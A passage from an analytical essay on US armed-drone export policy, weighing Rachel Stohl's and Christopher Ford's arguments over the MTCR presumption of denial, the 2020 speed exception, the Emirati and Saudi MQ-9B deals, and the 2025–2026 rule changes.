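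If officials judged buyers by their record, they would have to confront the Yemen strikes. A test of future risk leaves more room for argument, especially about the SeaGuardian, because a buyer can say it wants the aircraft to patrol the sea. The SeaGuardian is the maritime version of the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper.

The Emirati sale came first. On 10 November 2020 the US government notified Congress of a proposed sale of up to 18 "weapons-ready" MQ-9Bs for an estimated $2.97 billion, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *United Arab Emirates MQ-9B Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020). The drones were part of a larger package that included 50 F-35 fighters. In December the Senate rejected attempts to block it. Stohl's approval rule would also have required the consent of the House of Representatives, which Democrats controlled, so her proposal might well have changed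 the outcome.

The Biden administration stalled the package, and the Emirates withdrew their acceptance in 2021. The publicly reported dispute concerned the Emirates' use of Chinese technology. American officials still wanted a clear understanding of "Emirati obligations and actions before, during, and after delivery", according to Breaking Defense (2024). They seem to have been worried more about the security of American equipment than about the conduct of Emirati forces, though the request sounds like the assurances in the Action Plan.

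In February 2025 Alexander told Breaking Defense (2025) that he expected the deal "to move". As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the two governments have completed it.

Stone and Catchpole (2025) report in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in spring 2025 and that the rule change that September cleared the way for the sale. General Atomics had already promoted the deal on economic grounds in May, when its spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that a package of as many as 200 aircraft would create an estimated 46,000 American jobs. The spokesman also said the parties had not decided between FMS and DCS. By November the talks covered up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambits, uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, but the details were still under review, according to Army Recognition's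 *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia for up to 130 MQ-9B* (2025).

No formal notice to Congress of a Saudi MQ-9 sale had become public by late 2026. The kingdom's human rights record is probably not the reason, because the State Department approved other major weapons for it that September. Two of the possible sales, worth $5.75 billion together, covered guided-bomb kits and tank engines (Singsit, 2026, *US approves $5.75bn JDAM-ER, tank engine sales to Saudi Arabia*). The department approved the bomb kits even though critics of the Saudi record most often cite air strikes. It also approved F-35s (Reuters, 2026, *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia*), but that sale still had to go through congressional review, where Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected opposition.

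## The presumption of denial and the 2020 speed rule

Before July 2020, a Saudi or Emirati request for a Reaper faced a presumption of denial under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), regardless of either government's conduct. Stohl defended the presumption when the Trump administration dropped it for slower drones.

### What the presumption requires

The presumption covers every Category I item, whatever its purpose and even when the buyer is another member. Before making a rare exception, according to the Congressional Research Service, a government must weigh six factors, including the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will obtain the item. It must also get a binding promise from the buyer's government not to pass on the item, or copies of it, without consent. Members may never export factories for Category I systems.

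Stohl wrote in Responsible Statecraft in June 2020 that "a presumption of denial is NOT a no" and that governments had to "work to yes". She reads the presumption as placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell.

Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, defended the new policy and read the guidelines the same way. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020) compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence, which would be meaningless if no evidence could overcome it. He called it a "category mistake" to treat the guidelines as a ban.

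Stohl also said that exporters just had to "work a little harder", which understates how rarely they succeeded. For most governments outside a small circle of allies, the presumption did amount to a refusal. By April 2018 the United States had approved armed drones only for Britain, Italy and France, according to The Washington Post's *A new U.S. policy makes it (somewhat) easier to export drones* (2018). Italy had waited four years for its approval, according to *Drone Proliferation* (2017), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

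### The speed limit

The administration first tried to change the guidelines themselves, circulating a paper to the other members in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed treating Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, with cruise missiles excluded. It later offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h.

The MTCR decides by consensus, which the proposal failed to win in more than two years of talks, including five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. Ford complained that one member seemed to oppose anything the United States proposed, and later indicated that he meant Russia, as Mehta and Insinna (2020) reported for Defense News.

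On 24 July 2020 the United States went ahead without the other MTCR members. Ortagus (2020), in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*, announced that the government would use its "national discretion" to treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h as Category II. The MTCR's list did not change, so these drones stayed in Category I for every other member. American officials would still review each sale under the general arms transfer policy, and Ford stressed that there was no presumption of approval.

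The test uses maximum speed, although news reports often gave the lower cruise speed. The 2018 proposal defined maximum speed as the speed, measured in still air, that an aircraft must not exceed under airworthiness standards.

- The Reaper, a propeller aircraft, can reach about 445 km/h, so it passes easily.
- The Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance jet, has a maximum speed of about 630 km/h and also passes.
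- The Avenger, a faster jet drone from the Reaper's manufacturer, can reach about 740 km/h. It meets the American limit but would have failed the 700 km/h limit that Washington had offered its partners.

A Category I drone able to reach 850 km/h would have stayed under the presumption of denial. Ford explained that the lower figure was meant to leave a wider gap between drones and cruise missiles. He argued that the American policy did not need the gap because it excluded cruise missiles anyway.

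Ford justified using speed by arguing that slow drones pose little threat as carriers of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts widely regard faster vehicles as more effective for that purpose, though it calls the effect of a speed limit on proliferation unclear. Stohl did not really dispute Ford's point. She was concerned that armed drones can "change the nature of conflict" and kill civilians, which a slow drone with ordinary missiles can also do. But the MTCR exists to limit the means of delivering weapons of mass destruction. Stohl was defending it partly because it also held back conventional armed drones, and Ford had no reason to count the loss of that side effect as damage to the regime.

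### Acting alone in a voluntary regime

Her objection to the way Washington made the change is stronger. In comments that Kimball quotes, she said the decision "undermines a global regime" and "allows others to ignore international restraints". Members of a voluntary regime forgo profitable sales partly because they expect the others to do the same, so when one member redefines its own obligations, the rest have a reason to follow.

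Ford answered that the policy stayed within the guidelines, which leave the decision on each transfer to the exporting government. He also argued that a regime unable to adapt might break. His first argument holds for a single sale but is harder to defend for a whole class of aircraft. The guidelines describe such exports as rare, but a standing exception for the best-known American models could make them routine.

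Stohl and Ford also described the negotiations differently. Stohl said there had been "great and widespread opposition" among the closest US allies, according to Shephard's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Ford wrote that many partners had supported the reform. Even if a Russian veto explains why the proposal failed, the allies may still have objected to it.

In Washington, at least, the exception for drones became a precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in February 2018 that looser rules for drones could legitimise looser rules for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service. By September 2025 Tom Karako, a missile defence analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), was arguing for looser missile rules. In CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, he called the targeted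 spread of faster and more lethal American missiles and drones "part of the solution". A bill in Congress would have abolished the presumption of denial.

It is harder to tell whether other members loosened their rules. Ford himself complained that members seldom disclose when they consider the presumption overcome, so a change of practice could go unnoticed. The most suggestive case is Turkey, a member since 1997. It has exported the Akıncı, an armed drone with a payload of about 1,500 kg, three times the Category I threshold. Those exports followed the American decision, but the Akıncı had first flown in 2019, and Turkey had its own commercial reasons to sell it.

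### Who sells to whom

Stohl also warned that the change might encourage countries outside the MTCR to sell more drones to "less-desirable actors". China, which is not a member, had already sold armed drones to ten countries by 2017, including Myanmar, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. CNAS found that China had made every international transfer of armed drones up to then except the American sale to Britain.

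Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, blamed American restraint for this. He told Defense News that treating drones as missiles "doesn't work" and had let China take a significant part of the market, including sales to US allies and partners. Ford made the same argument in terms of proliferation, saying that if responsible sellers stay away, the least responsible ones take the market.

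The presumption explains only part of China's success, though. Jordan bought Chinese CH-4 drones after the Obama administration refused in 2014 to sell it the Predator XP, a case CNAS uses to show the drawbacks of American caution. The presumption did not apply to the Predator XP, an unarmed Category II drone, and officials refused the sale for other reasons.

Later data fit the argument about China even less well. Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023, when the data end, according to CNAS (2024) figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier*. Turkey made 65% of the sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. China's dominance had peaked in 2014, and Turkey had overtaken China by 2021.

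Turkey's success in selling drones does not fit well with either Ford's argument or Stohl's. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, whereas Ford describes members shut out of the market while outsiders sell freely. Its membership also means that its lead cannot be the reaction by non-members that Stohl predicted. The presumption of denial does not explain that lead either, because Turkey's best-selling drone, the TB2, falls outside Category I.

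Armed drones have kept spreading. By March 2025, 48 states operated medium-altitude, long-endurance armed drones such as the Reaper and the TB2, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Kenya, Rwanda and the Maldives were among the newest operators. But the spread was well under way before 2020, and these figures do not show that the American rule accelerated it.

Stohl's warning that Washington loses control after delivery is well founded, since Washington has few ways to enforce a buyer's promises. CNAS had already given the main counterargument in 2017, that a government that buys a Chinese drone makes no promises to Washington and American trainers cannot teach its crews to avoid civilian casualties. This argument holds only where the buyer can get a comparable drone elsewhere, because otherwise a refusal still keeps the weapon out of its hands.

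### How much there was to gain

Stohl thought the change would bring little commercial benefit because demand was moving to smaller drones that Category I did not cover. She added that it would not open markets that China and Israel already dominated, and that American manufacturers still had the Pentagon as a very large customer, regardless of the export rules.

She was right about demand, measured by number of aircraft. The Greek journalist Δημητράτος (2026), in *SIPRI*, reported the Swedish institute's export figures for 2022 to 2025. The United States exported 7,592 military drones, 95% of them to Ukraine, and Iran exported 6,800, almost all to Russia. Together the two countries accounted for 86% of the world total. Loitering munitions and other one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit the target, made up 97% of all exports, so the totals show little about who supplies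 reusable armed drones. Turkey ranked fifth with 381 drones but sold them to 28 countries. The figures also leave out the small first-person-view drones now common in Ukraine.

The market for large drones is still valuable. General Atomics had signed deals worth $12 billion for the MQ-9B by July 2026, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. The company counts close to a dozen nations that operate or have ordered the aircraft, and General Atomics Aeronautical Systems' *GA-ASI and MBDA Commit to Weapons Collaboration* (2026) lists Britain, Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Poland among them. Stohl underestimated this market if she meant that large drones had little commercial future.

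It is less clear how much of the business came from the speed rule. The five named buyers all belong to NATO, and Washington had sold Category I drones to NATO members before 2020. Buyers outside the alliance are a better test. The government notified Congress that it planned to sell four MQ-9Bs to Taiwan in November 2020, shortly before the Emirati notice, and 31 to India in February 2024. But India had asked for a maritime version of the Reaper before the rule existed, and the Emirati sale remains unfinished. The rule probably made approvals easier, but none of these cases shows that a sale would have failed without it.

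An unnamed industry source told Mehta and Insinna that the 2018 reforms had been slow to take effect and had led to few approvals for new countries. The source thought the speed rule would remove one obstacle, but that companies could still hit "brick walls" elsewhere in the review, for example if officials feared that a sale would upset a regional military balance. The United States later withheld large drones from Ukraine over another concern, that Russia might capture the technology, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025).

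Stohl's forecast of a small gain is also hard to reconcile with her other warnings. If the rule produced few extra sales, few extra drones would leave American control. She could reply that even one sale to the wrong buyer matters, and that the damage to the MTCR does not depend on the number of sales, but neither point would support predicting a large new flow of weapons.

### Her earlier position

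Six years before the speed rule, the task force whose work Stohl directed raised the same doubt as Ford. Its 2014 report, as quoted in a 2015 Stimson Center note, said the government should find out whether the presumption was still useful or "inadvertently fosters the growth of foreign UAV manufacturing capability". That passage did not recommend dropping the presumption. Still, Stohl left the question out when she cited the report in June 2020 as a model of a more comprehensive approach.

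Her 2015 article with Peter Lichtenbaum in Breaking Defense was closer still to the later policy. She and Lichtenbaum wanted the grounds for exceptions to be published, and suggested that these include a drone's characteristics and the benefit to American industry. They also proposed different levels of restriction for different features, listing speed first.

In 2020 the government did publish a ground for exceptions, based on speed. Stohl could still object without contradicting herself. Besides speed, the 2015 list included radar visibility, surveillance equipment and the ability to operate in swarms, and the authors presented these features as security concerns beyond the existing thresholds. They did not suggest that low speed alone should lift the presumption. They also wanted officials to weigh the security risks and benefits of the intended use, whereas the 2020 rule lifted the presumption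 for a type of aircraft before anyone had named a buyer.

Stohl's remaining objections in 2020 were that the decision was unilateral and, as she saw it, focused only on short-term economic gain. The second objection was too strong, because Ford had offered a non-proliferation argument that the task force had taken seriously. Stohl did not answer that argument in her July comments.

### From missiles to fighter jets

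The industry source had feared that a Democratic administration might reverse the speed rule, but the Biden administration kept it. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, it went further by giving officials more flexibility over exports to certain recipients, according to Karako in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025). Unlike the 2020 exception, which had depended on the aircraft, this change depended more on the buyer.

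On 15 September 2025, the second Trump administration began to review drones like crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. The 2020 decision, by contrast, kept the regime's categories and moved slower drones into the less restrictive one. The 2025 announcement set no speed limit, so a jet drone that was too fast to qualify in 2020 may now avoid the presumption of denial too. It is uncertain whether the change covers every drone. Karako spoke of "all" drones in the CSIS discussion but wrote of "certain" drones in his commentary.

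Horowitz had more or less predicted this. In 2020 he welcomed the speed rule as a possible improvement but said it addressed "issues for current platforms" and could cause trouble as drones developed. He preferred to treat drones as aircraft, as CNAS had recommended in 2017. The speed test was the main American exception for about five years.

The department said the new approach would speed up decisions and open "new markets for the U.S. UAS industry", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in drone export policy to open new markets, State Department says* (2025). It also said the MTCR remained important to US security. Air Force Times' *How Washington’s drone policy is catching up to reality* said it was still unclear which drones the government would consider acceptable to export, and to whom. Stohl and Lichtenbaum had complained of much the same uncertainty ten years earlier.

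Stohl does not seem to have commented publicly on the September 2025 decision. Her 2020 objection to the United States acting alone applies more strongly to that decision, because it again changed its approach without the other members' agreement and this time announced no technical limit.

SIPRI (2026) reports that advances in guidance, propulsion and payload are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. It adds that the MTCR covers only part of the threat and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones. Horowitz's argument fits a Reaper, which takes off, lands and flies again, but not the one-way drones that now dominate exports by number.

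In the latest American change, in August 2026, the Commerce Department eased its controls on smaller, dual-use drones. It raised the flight time at which certain national security restrictions apply from 30 minutes to three hours, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). It also tightened controls on exports to some countries, especially those under sanctions or embargoes. The new rule may therefore help American companies export smaller drones, which Stohl had said the 2020 change would not do.
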